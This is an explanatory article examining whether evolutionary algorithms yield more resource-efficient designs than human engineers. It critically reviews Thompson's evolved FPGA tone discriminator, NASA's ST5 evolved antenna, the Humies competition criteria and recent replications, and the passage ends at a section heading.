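# Do evolutionary algorithms produce more resource-efficient designs than human engineers, and what does the answer imply for AI development?

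## What would it mean for evolution to design more efficiently than an engineer?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a test, and builds the next generation from random variations on the better ones. The user has to be able to recognise a good design but doesn't need to know how to construct one. Researchers have worked on such methods since the 1950s and 1960s and have used them to produce electrical circuits, antennas, lenses, neural networks and computer programs. Some, but not all, of the results use fewer parts or less computation than the designs engineers had been using. People often cite two of them, a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s and an antenna that a NASA team evolved for a spacecraft, as evidence that evolution produces more resource-efficient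 designs than engineers do.

The idea of designing by evolution has been tied to artificial intelligence from the start. John Koza, who developed the evolution of computer programs into a field called genetic programming, traces the history in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010). In 1948 Alan Turing listed "genetical or evolutionary search" as one of three routes to intelligent machines, and in 1950 he compared the structure of the machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. People now argue that natural selection produced human brains without a blueprint, so if blind search also outdoes engineers at circuits and antennas, where anyone can measure the result, it might outdo them at building minds. Much of the disagreement about this argument comes from the ambiguity of "outdoes."

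### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Suppose an engineer has six resistors, of 2, 3, 5, 8, 11 and 15 ohms, and wants to join some of them end to end to get 20 ohms with as few parts as possible. (Resistances joined this way simply add up.)

The user first needs an encoding, a way of writing each design down so that a program can alter it. Here the encoding is a string of six digits, one for each resistor in the order above, with 1 for "in the circuit" and 0 for "left out". The string 101010 stands for 2 + 5 + 11 = 18 ohms. The encoding also fixes the search space, the set of all designs it can express, which here contains 2⁶ = 64 designs. This encoding can't express a circuit with resistors wired in parallel, so the algorithm can never find one.

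The fitness function then scores each candidate. In this example, a candidate starts at 100 and loses 10 points for every ohm it is away from the target and 1 point for every resistor it uses. The string 101010 is two ohms off and uses three resistors, so it scores 77.

The run starts with a small population of random strings, say four. Selection keeps the best two. Crossover recombines the survivors by cutting both at the same point and swapping their tails, so cutting 101010 and 010001 after the third digit produces the children 101001 and 010010. Mutation flips each digit of a child with some small probability. Suppose the only digit it flips is the first digit of 101001.

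| String | How it arose | Resistors | Total (ohms) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101010 | random start, kept | 2, 5, 11 | 18 | 77 |
| 010001 | random start, kept | 3, 15 | 18 | 78 |
| 110100 | random start, discarded | 2, 3, 8 | 13 | 27 |
| 010011 | random start, discarded | 3, 11, 15 | 29 | 7 |
| 001001 | crossover, then mutation | 5, 15 | 20 | 98 |
| 010010 | crossover | 3, 11 | 14 | 38 |

The two parents and two children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. It stops after a set number of rounds or when the best score has not improved for a while, since nothing in the program indicates that 98 is the highest possible score. The lucky flip keeps the example short. An engineer would try all 64 designs, but a hundred resistors would give about 10³⁰ designs, too many to test.

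This version, with strings and crossover, is a genetic algorithm. Other evolutionary algorithms drop or add steps. In *AutoNumerics-Zero*, Real, Rossini and colleagues (2023) evolved short programs that approximate functions such as the exponential using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They started from empty programs and used no crossover. Each mutation randomly inserted an operation, deleted one, or rewired a connection, and a second optimiser then tuned the constants in each child. Selection favoured programs close to the best available trade-offs between accuracy and length, rather than combining the two into one score as the resistor example does.

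### Running cost and search cost

People who call evolution "efficient" do not always specify whether they mean that the finished design uses few resources or that the search for it did. A finished design may use parts, chip area, energy, time or computation, and one that uses very little of these can still take a great deal of work to find. The winning resistor circuit has two parts, and finding it took six tests, plus the time of whoever chose the encoding and wrote the fitness function.

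Evolutionary search can take a lot of computing. Koza's group obtained two patentable industrial controllers from a run of 28.8 days on a cluster of 1,000 machines, or about 79 machine-years. Faster computers shorten such runs, and Koza expected an 80-hour run of 2010 to take about 48 minutes a decade later, but human labour does not shrink in the same way. *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* (Sekanina, 2005) concedes that designing the evolutionary process may be harder than doing the design directly. Koza's group had less difficulty. It encoded lenses in the table format that optical designers already use, and circuits as ordinary component lists, with no special insight into either field. Even so, most of the computer time in Koza's list of successes went on simulating lenses, circuits and the like, and a good simulator depends on a great deal of engineering knowledge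 supplied by people.

Whether a costly search is worth it depends on how often people will use the result. If design A was dearer to find than design B but is cheaper to run, A has repaid the difference after N uses, where

N = (search cost of A − search cost of B) / (running cost of B − running cost of A).

In a hypothetical case, an evolved program costs $60,000 to find and 3 cents per use, while an engineer's program costs $20,000 to write and 5 cents per use. The break-even point is $40,000 / $0.02 = 2 million uses. A company that runs the program a million times a day breaks even in two days. A laboratory that runs it a thousand times a year would need two thousand years, so the engineer's program is the better choice for the laboratory. If the evolved program is no cheaper to run, it never breaks even.

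Real and colleagues rely on this reasoning. Their searches ran on between 100 and 10,000 processes for one to four days, which they think 100 modern high-end processors could reproduce. They assume that the savings from all later uses will outweigh the computation used in the search. That assumption is safe for the exponential function, which scientific software computes constantly, but it would be much less safe for a part built only once.

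### What makes a comparison fair

If a researcher announces an evolved design with half the parts of the standard one, we should check four things before crediting evolution with the reduction.

For a fair comparison, the evolved design and the engineer's must meet the same specification. This is hard to arrange because an algorithm optimises only what the fitness function measures, while the engineer usually had more in mind. Koza, a leading advocate of genetic programming, grants that the fitness measure generally omits some of the considerations, conscious or not, behind the original invention. An engineer may have added components so that a circuit tolerates heat or so that a factory can test it, and an evolved circuit without them is smaller because it meets fewer requirements.

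An evolved design should be compared with a real human design, ideally by someone who was trying to minimise the same quantity. Patents are a convenient source of human designs. Koza's group gave genetic programming the specifications of six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and six lens systems patented between 1940 and 2000. It matched the function of all twelve, and in ten cases the result did not infringe the patent. This is good evidence that many different designs can do the same job, but weak evidence about efficiency because, as Koza points out, a patented design need not be optimal. Real and colleagues set a harder test by comparing their programs for computing exponentials with every established method they could identify, including ones that mathematicians built specifically to minimise the worst error.

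Budgets should be comparable too. Comparing an evolutionary algorithm that runs for a month on a thousand machines with an engineer who works for an afternoon mostly measures the difference in spending. A better comparison would give the engineer the same machines and ordinary optimisation software. Engineers also benefit from earlier work that nobody counts when assessing a single design, such as the centuries mathematicians took to develop the standard methods for approximating functions.

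Finally, the evolutionary run needs a simple baseline to beat. The usual one is random sampling, which means drawing candidates independently and keeping the best, with no selection between rounds. In the resistor problem, 150 random draws include the best circuit about 91% of the time, so an evolutionary run that needed 150 tests would owe nothing to selection. Without this check, credit for a good result may belong to the computer's speed, or to an encoding so well chosen that good designs are common in it. Some researchers do make the comparison. Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*, describe a search for algebraic expressions in which genetic programming beat random search, exhaustive search and a standard mathematical construction by several orders of magnitude, in either time or the size of the result. (Lee Spector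 led that work.)

Some problems also have a lower bound, a proved minimum that no design can go below. None of the six resistors is 20 ohms by itself, so two parts is the minimum, and evolution can't improve on an engineer who spots 5 + 15. Sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put a list in order, are a more serious example. Valsalam notes in *Evolving Minimal Size Sorting Networks*, a prize entry based on a 2010 thesis, that mathematicians had by then proved the minimum only for lists of up to eight items, and that a human method already reached it. For longer lists, a record could stand for decades without anyone knowing how far it was from the minimum.

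### How the field has judged itself

Researchers in evolutionary computation have their own standard for success, and efficiency is not part of it. Koza and colleagues call an automatically produced result "human-competitive" if it meets any one of eight criteria:

- A: someone patented it in the past, it improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify for a patent today.
- B: it equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new science at the time.
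- C: it equals or beats an entry in a database or archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- D: it is publishable as a new scientific result regardless of its mechanical origin.
- E: it equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people had made steady improvements.
- F: it equals or beats something the field considered an achievement when it first appeared.
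- G: it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- H: it holds its own in, or wins, a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote.

By 2010 Koza had counted 76 results from genetic programming alone that passed the test. The standard was not equally demanding for all of them, and one result was the rediscovery of a filter layout that George Campbell patented in 1917.

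Since 2004 the field has also held an annual competition for such results, the Human-Competitive Awards or "Humies", with $10,000 in prizes. The organisers replaced the eight criteria with four starting in 2026 (both lists are on the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page). A result must now be patentable today as a new invention, have appeared in a peer-reviewed scientific journal as a new result regardless of its evolutionary origin, beat the most recent human solution to a long-standing or previously unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty, or win a regulated competition with human contestants. Matching an old human result is no longer enough. AutoNumerics-Zero won the gold award in the first year under the new rules.

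Neither list has a criterion for the resources a search uses. A result that took a month on a thousand machines qualifies on the same terms as one that took a minute, and a design with more parts than the human one can qualify if it is new enough to patent. The Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027 requires authors to supply eleven items, including the letters of the criteria they claim and a statement of why their work deserves to win, but not the computing they used or the number of runs that failed. Authors must also describe the method in enough detail to make independent reproduction credible. The organisers insist on an "arms length" standard, meaning that the benchmark must come from outside the author's institution and close associates.

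The judges are selective. In the first year, the Humies gave several small prizes labelled "Not Human-Competitive", one of them to Sekanina. In 2025, the judges chose eight finalists from 15 entries and made four awards, according to SIGEvolution's *Volume 18, Issue 3* (2025), the newsletter of the field's professional society. But they can only choose from the work that authors nominate themselves, and the authors also argue their own case. Valsalam, for example, claimed that one set of sorting networks met six of the eight old criteria.

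Kannappan and colleagues reviewed the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013. The most common ground for qualifying was being publishable as new science, with 29 winners, followed by indisputable difficulty, with 26. Only nine qualified through a contest with human players or human-written programs, the criterion that depends least on opinion. They also found that many winners had built expert knowledge into the search. They approve of this, which is reasonable if the aim is a good design, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the result came from evolution.

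The winners covered 21 domains, so the successes are not confined to one area of engineering. But nobody can calculate a success rate from them, because a team whose evolved circuit came out larger than the engineer's has nothing to enter.

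## Did evolution find a smaller circuit than an engineer could have designed?

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit at the University of Sussex in 1996, eight years before the Humies began. It remains a favourite example of evolution needing fewer parts than an engineer would. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson presents the task as a first step towards signal processing rather than a product, though he could imagine a similar circuit decoding data sent down a telephone line.

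### The experiment

The hardware was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits held in its memory. Loading new bits turns it into a different circuit. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a pre-release Xilinx XC6216, which had 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could combine two or three signals from its four neighbours in a simple logic function and pass on the result, or pass a neighbour's signal straight across. No setting of the cells could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

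The task is hard because the two tones repeat every 1 millisecond and every 0.1 milliseconds, while a signal gets through a cell in under 5 nanoseconds. A simple chain of 5-nanosecond cells would need 10,000 of them to delay a signal by half a period of the faster tone, and the whole chip has 4,096. Engineers normally measure time with a clock signal or with a resistor and capacitor, and Thompson grants that either would have made the task trivially easy. He supplied neither, and many people thought that 100 cells could not do the job alone.

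Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, which set the cell's function and the source of each of its outputs. There are about 10⁵⁴² such strings. The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings. In every generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents that it picked by rank, so that the top string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. It applied crossover with a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

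To test a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. A separate circuit added up the output voltage over each burst. Thompson then calculated

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |

where i is the total for one burst, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. A candidate scores well if its average output differs a lot between the tones. The vertical bars mean that the sign of the difference is ignored, so either tone may be the one that gives 5 volts. The two constants differ slightly because of a quirk in the measurement. When Thompson set both to 1, circuits that merely copied the input to the output earned a little credit, and evolution got stuck on them. In still earlier attempts he had checked only whether the output counted as a logical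 0 or 1, and those runs failed. A usable score had to reward very small improvements.

None of the 50 random circuits could do the task, and the best put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was copying its input. By generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one, with very odd waveforms in between. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson saw no further change when he continued the run to generation 5,000.

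Testing each candidate with ten half-second bursts takes 5 seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 candidates take 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days. Thompson reports two to three weeks on an ordinary desktop PC, including some time for saving data. He says the run "consumed no human time" because he was busy with another project, but that excludes the work of building the electronics, calibrating the score and trying the version that failed. He did not run a random-sampling baseline, but selection very probably explains the result, given the huge number of possible strings and the slow, steady improvement.

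### Which cells mattered

Thompson next tested how much of the 10 × 10 corner the finished circuit used. He first traced the wires and removed everything with no path to the output, about half the cells and connections. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its result at 0 or 1) and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another. A few cells had effects too small for the test to detect individually, but clamping them all together visibly harmed performance. Thompson checked those cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

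Thompson was left with 32 cells that he could not clamp without making the circuit worse. Some of these had no wired path to the output. Clamping the unconnected cells in one corner had small effects, such as stray pulses or a slight delay in switching. Clamping another unconnected cell severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell received the result it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

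Later tests by Thompson's group narrowed down how the circuit works without fully explaining it. The output changes only when the input wave falls. Within 200 nanoseconds, it settles at the right level for the length of the pulse that just ended, yet the group could detect no activity in the circuit during the pulse. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour. Something on the original chip must change slowly during the pulse, and the group guessed that it was a stray capacitance charging or discharging. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose delays are critical, which explains why altering them disturbs the output.

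Engineers deliberately avoid such effects. To predict a circuit in full detail, a designer would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon on the chip and for their influence on one another. Since nobody can do that, designers divide a circuit into modules, limit how the modules can interact, and build larger modules out of smaller ones. A clock also makes the circuit easier to predict, because it gives each component time to settle before the next one uses its output. Thompson argued in 1995, in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, that these rules keep design manageable for people and that evolution can do without them. An evolutionary algorithm tests each circuit and keeps it if it works, without having to predict its behaviour. Leakage between neighbouring wires, which a designer would suppress, can therefore become part of how the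 circuit works.

The logic cells are another example. Each is a powerful amplifier made of a few transistors. It acts as a logic gate only if its output has time to reach one extreme or the other, which Thompson's setup did not guarantee.

Dropping the rules can help even when a circuit doesn't exploit odd physics. In an earlier simulation, Thompson evolved a slow oscillator from 100 gates with delays of a few nanoseconds. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) explains that it combined two fast oscillations of almost the same frequency. Two such signals drift in and out of step at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies, so 100 MHz and 100.004 MHz would produce a 4 kHz beat. The difference is that people could analyse this circuit. *Evolutionary hardware design* (Sekanina) points out that a simulator can always reconstruct a circuit that evolved in simulation, whereas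 one that evolved on a physical chip may depend on features that the model leaves out.

### Smaller than what?

Thompson thinks it "reasonable to claim" that the circuit uses significantly less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, but adds that "such assertions are always open to attack from genius designers". He did not give the task to an engineer, and he cites no human design to compare with his 32 cells. Layzell, also at Sussex, wrote that the component count was significantly lower than one would expect from a conventional approach, but also cited no conventional circuit for comparison.

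We can roughly guess what an engineer would have done. An engineer without a clock can build one by joining an odd number of inverting cells in a ring, which oscillates on its own. A ring of five 5-nanosecond cells would repeat every 50 nanoseconds. Suppose it drives a binary counter that restarts whenever the input rises. The counter's fourteenth digit turns to 1 after 8,192 cycles, or about 410 microseconds. The slow tone stays high for 500 microseconds and the fast tone for only 50, so that digit distinguishes the two tones. If each digit takes two to four cells, the ring and counter need between 33 and 61 cells, plus a few to reset the counter and hold the output.

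This sketch is untested and does not account for the difficulty of fitting the wiring into a 10 × 10 corner. But it suggests that a conventional circuit would need tens of cells rather than hundreds or thousands. The evolved circuit might use half as many cells as a conventional one, or nearly as many. Each cell contains a one-bit memory that Thompson did not make available to evolution. An engineer who could use those memories might need fewer than 32 cells.

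The figure of 32 may also understate what the evolved circuit uses. Clamping fixes the result a cell computes but doesn't affect signals passing across it, so the count can miss cells that serve only as wiring. And if the group's guess about stray capacitance is right, the circuit contains the kind of timing component that Thompson had withheld to make the problem hard. That component needed no extra hardware because it was already on the chip, but a conventional designer would not be allowed to rely on it.

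The algorithm did not optimise for small size either, as the fitness function contains no term for it. Thompson's tentative explanation is that populations like his tend to drift towards designs that most mutations leave unharmed. A circuit that depends on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can do damage. If this explanation is right, the small size was a by-product, and a search that rewarded it directly might have found an even smaller circuit.

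Popular accounts usually give the number of working gates as 37. That figure goes back at least to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), which also mentions five cells that were disconnected from the rest. Thompson's 32 appears to include the disconnected cells already, so the article may have counted them twice. The difference is small, but the article also compares the circuit with a traditional sound processor containing "hundreds of thousands" of logic blocks. That comparison is unfair because a sound processor does far more than distinguish two tones. Hacker News user rkagerer linked to the article, repeated the figure of 37 and called the circuit "more compact than anything a human engineer would ever come up with", without Thompson's caveat about genius designers.

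### What happens when the conditions change

During the run the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit works perfectly over that 10-degree range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C, the output for the fast tone began to drop out briefly. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for the slow tone became unsteady. At its normal temperature the circuit gives a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which is a good margin. Heat and cold shift those limits until one of the test tones falls between them.

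Layzell calls the circuit's temperature range small by conventional standards. Thompson thinks a wider range could not reasonably be expected, because the population was never exposed to temperatures outside it. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it does not make the circuit comparable to an engineer's design, which would normally have to meet a wider specification.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit's performance also dropped on another chip of the same model.

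For a manufacturer, this changes the break-even calculation. A hundred generations take 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. If every chip needed that much adaptation (and a new chip might need more than a new corner of the old one), part of the search would have to be repeated for every copy sold. Seven hours of testing per chip is a long time to spend on saving, at best, a few dozen cells.

Thompson had anticipated this problem, and in 1995 he listed several remedies: varying the temperature or supply voltage during evolution, testing each candidate on more than one chip, making evolution reuse the same building blocks across a chip, or accepting that every copy will need further adaptation. The 1996 paper contains a plan to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures by heat pumps and run at a range of supply voltages. A candidate would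 have to work on all of them to score well. The tests could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer.

By 1998 Thompson had designed a testing environment along these lines, which he called the Evolvatron. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes it as a way to expose circuits to controlled environmental pressures while they evolve, so that the final design is more robust. A circuit that has to work on many chips can't depend on a stray capacitance peculiar to one of them, and may need extra cells to replace that capacitance's effect. It would be much better to compare the size of an engineer's circuit with the size of one that passes such a test than with 32 cells. The tests also need to cover more than temperature and voltage, since an oscillator that Bird and Layzell evolved turned out to be amplifying radio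 signals from the air (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

### Repeating the experiment

For years, others could not easily check Thompson's result. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after his experiments, and manufacturers stopped publishing the format of the bitstream, the file that configures an FPGA. Researchers can't evolve a circuit at that level without knowing what each bit controls. The work became practical again after Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser reverse-engineered the bitstream of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap, low-power FPGA.

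Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator with a target frequency on an iCE40 chip, a task Thompson had tackled before the tone discriminator. The circuits could use 96 of the chip's blocks but no clock. A population of 50 reached the target within 100 generations, but the best circuit's frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz when they measured it over a longer time.

They then loaded that circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz with a different waveform. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. After they refrigerated the chip at 7 °C, the circuit did nothing for several minutes, until the chip warmed up. In both cases the circuit recovered at its normal temperature.

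The same team also built an oscillator by hand, joining all the blocks in a sequence, and ran it on four chips. Its frequency varied from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. The comparison with the evolved circuit is uneven, because the handmade one had no target frequency and was free to run fast. But it shows that the chips were similar enough for a conventional circuit to work on all of them. The counter sketched above would tolerate that spread, since it still works if its ring runs 10% slow.

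The tone discriminator takes much longer to evolve, and in 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still working on it. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports success on an iCE40, so the result does not depend on one discontinued chip. The researchers first had to speed up the search. Loading a circuit took Whitley's team about 3.5 seconds, and *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) notes that a single experiment can need 250,000 reconfigurations, the same as the number of tests in Thompson's run. At 3.5 seconds each, loading alone would take about ten days. The 2022 replication reconfigured its chip more than 130 times as fast as previous approaches, which would cut the loading time to about two hours. The time spent playing the tones would stay the same unless researchers shortened the bursts.

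*Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes evolving the functions of the cells on a low-cost hobbyist board, aiming to finish within hours or days. It compares evolution with reservoir computing rather than with an engineer's design. Reservoir computing leaves a network of fixed components as it is and trains only the layer that reads its output. Beating that baseline would show that evolution can improve on an untrained circuit, but an engineer's circuit would be harder to beat.

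## Are evolved antennas better than the ones engineers design?

A group at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites, while a contractor was designing one for the same spacecraft by conventional methods. This gave the group an engineer's design to compare with its own, which Thompson lacked for his circuit. Few evolved designs have such a counterpart, and Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, call the parallel effort good fortune. The satellites, each about 53 cm across and weighing 25 kg, went into orbit on 22 March 2006 to test new hardware and measure the Earth's magnetic field. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, they carried the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

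### What the antenna had to do

Each satellite needed two antennas, one on the top and one on the bottom, to exchange data with a large dish on the ground. An antenna's gain in a given direction is the power it sends that way relative to an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Engineers express gain in decibels, where 0 means equal power and every 3 decibels doubles it. For circularly polarised waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel, the unit is the dBic.

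ST5 required a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis. The same antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide. The mission also limited how much of the signal could bounce back from the antenna into its cable, which is usually measured by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR). The VSWR is 1 when nothing bounces back. ST5 allowed a VSWR of up to 1.2 when transmitting, a loss of less than 1% of the power, and up to 1.5 when receiving, a loss of 4%. It is hard to get such a wide beam of circularly polarised waves over such a wide range of frequencies.

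The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University won the contract to design and build the antennas. It used its own expertise and ordinary design software to produce a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires spiral around a common axis. A phasing circuit feeds the wires a quarter of a cycle apart.

### How the Ames group searched

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes two genetic algorithms. For both, the group decided from past experience that the antenna would have four identical arms of bent wire, each turned 90° from its neighbours, so the search had to design only one arm.

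One algorithm evolved only unbranched arms and encoded each arm as the coordinates of its bends, which takes 12 numbers for an arm of four segments. It kept the better half of a population of 50 in each generation and stopped after at most 100 generations, or about 2,500 designs.

The other algorithm let the wire fork. Each candidate was a small program of drawing commands, like those that steer the "turtle" in the teaching language LOGO. One command adds a wire of a given length and thickness, and others rotate the direction of the next wire about one of three axes. The wire forks wherever the program branches. The population was 200 candidates.

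The group tested the candidates in NEC4, a standard antenna simulator. The spacecraft is 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which makes it slow to simulate in full, so during the search the group modeled the antenna on an infinite metal plate. It then checked the best designs on a plate with the shape and size of the spacecraft's top.

For the branching algorithm, the score was

F = v × g × o,

and lower was better. Here v is based on the VSWR at the two frequencies. It penalises values close to or above the permitted limits heavily and gives no credit for going below 1.1. The simulator also calculated the gain in about 800 directions. The term g starts at 1 and grows with every shortfall below 0.5 dBic, a target slightly above the requirement to allow for errors in the simulation. The term o starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 for every direction in which the gain is not above zero. Because the three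 terms multiply, a candidate can't make up for a bad match to its cable by having a very good beam as easily as it could if they were added.

The algorithm scored each candidate several times, with small random errors in its joint angles and wire thickness, and used the worst score. A design that worked only if built perfectly would therefore score badly. This is a simulated version of the tests on many chips that Thompson planned for his circuits. As a side effect, the antennas worked over a wider range of frequencies.

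The best branching antenna, ST5-3-10, looks like an unwound paper clip. "No human would build an antenna as crazy as this," Jason Lohn, who led the group, said in a NASA feature. The program that described it used up to a dozen turns in a row where two would have done, but the extra turns did not make the wire longer.

### What "93% efficiency" measures

The figures people usually quote come from Linden and colleagues' 2006 paper. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two of the contractor's helices achieved 38% efficiency, a helix paired with an evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. People have also cited these numbers in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive.

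The paper does not define "efficiency", and the word may not have its usual meaning in antenna engineering, which is the share of the input power that leaves as radio waves. Under that meaning, a pair of evolved antennas would need only 41% as much power as a pair of helices to radiate the same signal, a very large saving on a satellite whose solar panels supply 20 to 25 watts. But if each antenna radiated a fixed share of its power, and the power divided equally between the two, the mixed pair should have come out at about 66%, halfway between 38% and 93%, rather than at 80%. Either the antennas affected each other on the mock-up, or the power divided unequally, or the percentage measures something else, such as how well the pair covered the required directions. The paper's own explanation of the power saving supports the last possibility, because it attributes the saving to high gain over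 a wider range of angles, which lets the satellite send data at the full rate from more positions.

The paper doesn't identify who took these measurements either. Its plots cover a pair of helices, and a helix combined with an evolved antenna called ST5-104.33, but the antenna that flew was ST5-33-142-7. The paper has no plot for two evolved antennas, the arrangement that the 93% figure refers to.

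NASA flew both types of antenna rather than that arrangement. Carlisle, Webb and Slavin (2004), writing for the project team in *Space Technology 5*, report that it was developing both types and mounting one antenna on each deck. Both types flew, according to the bibliographic record of the group's later journal paper. The mission's figure would therefore be 80% if the flown antenna performed like the one on the mock-up. After the flight, NASA's *Enabling Technologies* page listed the evolved antenna as having "operated well within specification". This is good evidence that the antenna worked, but not that it outperformed the helix on the other deck.

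### Did both sides have the same target?

The mission had a list of requirements and a "desired" pattern, with gain rising to 2 dBic at 80° from the axis and 4 dBic at 90°, because the Earth would often be at those angles. The managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to the desired pattern. Lohn and colleagues explained in 2003 that the contractor designed the helix to do this, so it did not strictly meet the original requirements. The Ames group aimed only to meet the requirements.

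Each team therefore did better than the other at its own goal. Lohn, Hornby and Linden left out this distinction when they entered their antenna for the 2004 Humies. They wrote that the contractor's helix had not met the mission requirements and theirs had, but didn't mention that the managers found the helix acceptable. The abstract in the same entry calls the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) later wrote in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that the original antennas from both algorithms had outperformed it.

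The evolved antenna met its requirements slightly less fully than the entry suggests. Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed the gain pattern, but the measured VSWR was slightly above the limit. The group blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass without the mismatch.

One clear advantage of the evolved design is that it needs no phasing circuit, which removes a step from design and fabrication and leaves less to go wrong. The group thought it might not need a matching network either, although a simple one was an option for the flight version. However, ST5-3-10 was slightly difficult to make without automated wire-bending and soldering machines.

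The possible power saving is harder to count on this mission. The project was two years past its critical design review when its orbit changed, and the team wanted to alter the spacecraft as little as possible. A better antenna could give the spacecraft more margin, but the team had little chance to fit a smaller battery or solar array.

### Three person-months against five

Lohn and colleagues estimated that the first prototype of ST5-3-10 took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. If this is right, the evolved antenna took less labor to develop and worked at least as well, so there is no break-even point to calculate. But the estimate comes from the team that evolved the antenna, has no breakdown of the hours, and covers only one antenna. It also leaves out both sides' earlier experience. The group had been evolving antennas since 2001, Derek Linden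 had written a doctoral thesis on the subject in 1997, and the contractor had years of experience too.

The computing was modest. NASA's feature describes 35 networked PCs, and SpaceNews reported about 10 hours for the initial design. Together, that would be 350 machine-hours, or about two weeks on one PC, though the group performed many runs and chose the best result. Bruce Blevins of the contractor's laboratory told NASA that an experienced designer would need 12 years of full-time work to process 100,000 designs, with no guarantee of finding one as good. His comparison is generous to evolution because it assumes that an engineer tests designs by hand, at about four an hour. In practice, engineers use theory to rule out most designs and can use an optimiser to search the rest.

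The better evidence of a saving comes from an unplanned change of orbit. ST5 was due to share a rocket to an orbit reaching about 35,000 km, but no shared launch was available in time, so NASA booked a smaller, dedicated rocket and moved the satellites to an elliptical orbit between 300 and 4,500 km up. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of its axis. ST5-3-10 could not meet this requirement, because an antenna with four symmetrical arms sends no signal straight along its axis.

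The group switched to a single arm, ruled out branches because they had been hard to build accurately, and replaced the fitness term that counted bad directions with one that rewarded even gain all round the spinning satellite. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) reports that the group evolved and built two new antennas within a month of the change, and that both performed acceptably. Blevins, from the contractor's side, co-authored the paper. The group could reuse the encoding, simulator and fitness function, which had taken most of the labour in the first design. But people made the decisions about arms and branches, for reasons of symmetry and manufacturing that the algorithm could not have discovered.

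It is less clear that evolution was needed to design the antenna. Lohn and colleagues say they did not compare their algorithms with each other or with other search techniques because their goal was to produce a working antenna. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much selection contributed.

Evolution was also only partly responsible for the group's next design, an antenna for the communications satellite TDRS-C. The group ran about 150 evolutionary searches of up to 50,000 tests each. It then improved the best design from each search by hill climbing, which alters a single design at random and keeps the change if it helps, and repeated this with the best 23. If every search used its full budget, hill climbing accounted for about 17 million of the 25 million tests. One design beat the specification and could replace two separate types of antenna element in the satellite's plans,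 which is a real reduction in complexity.

### Small antennas and the Chu limit

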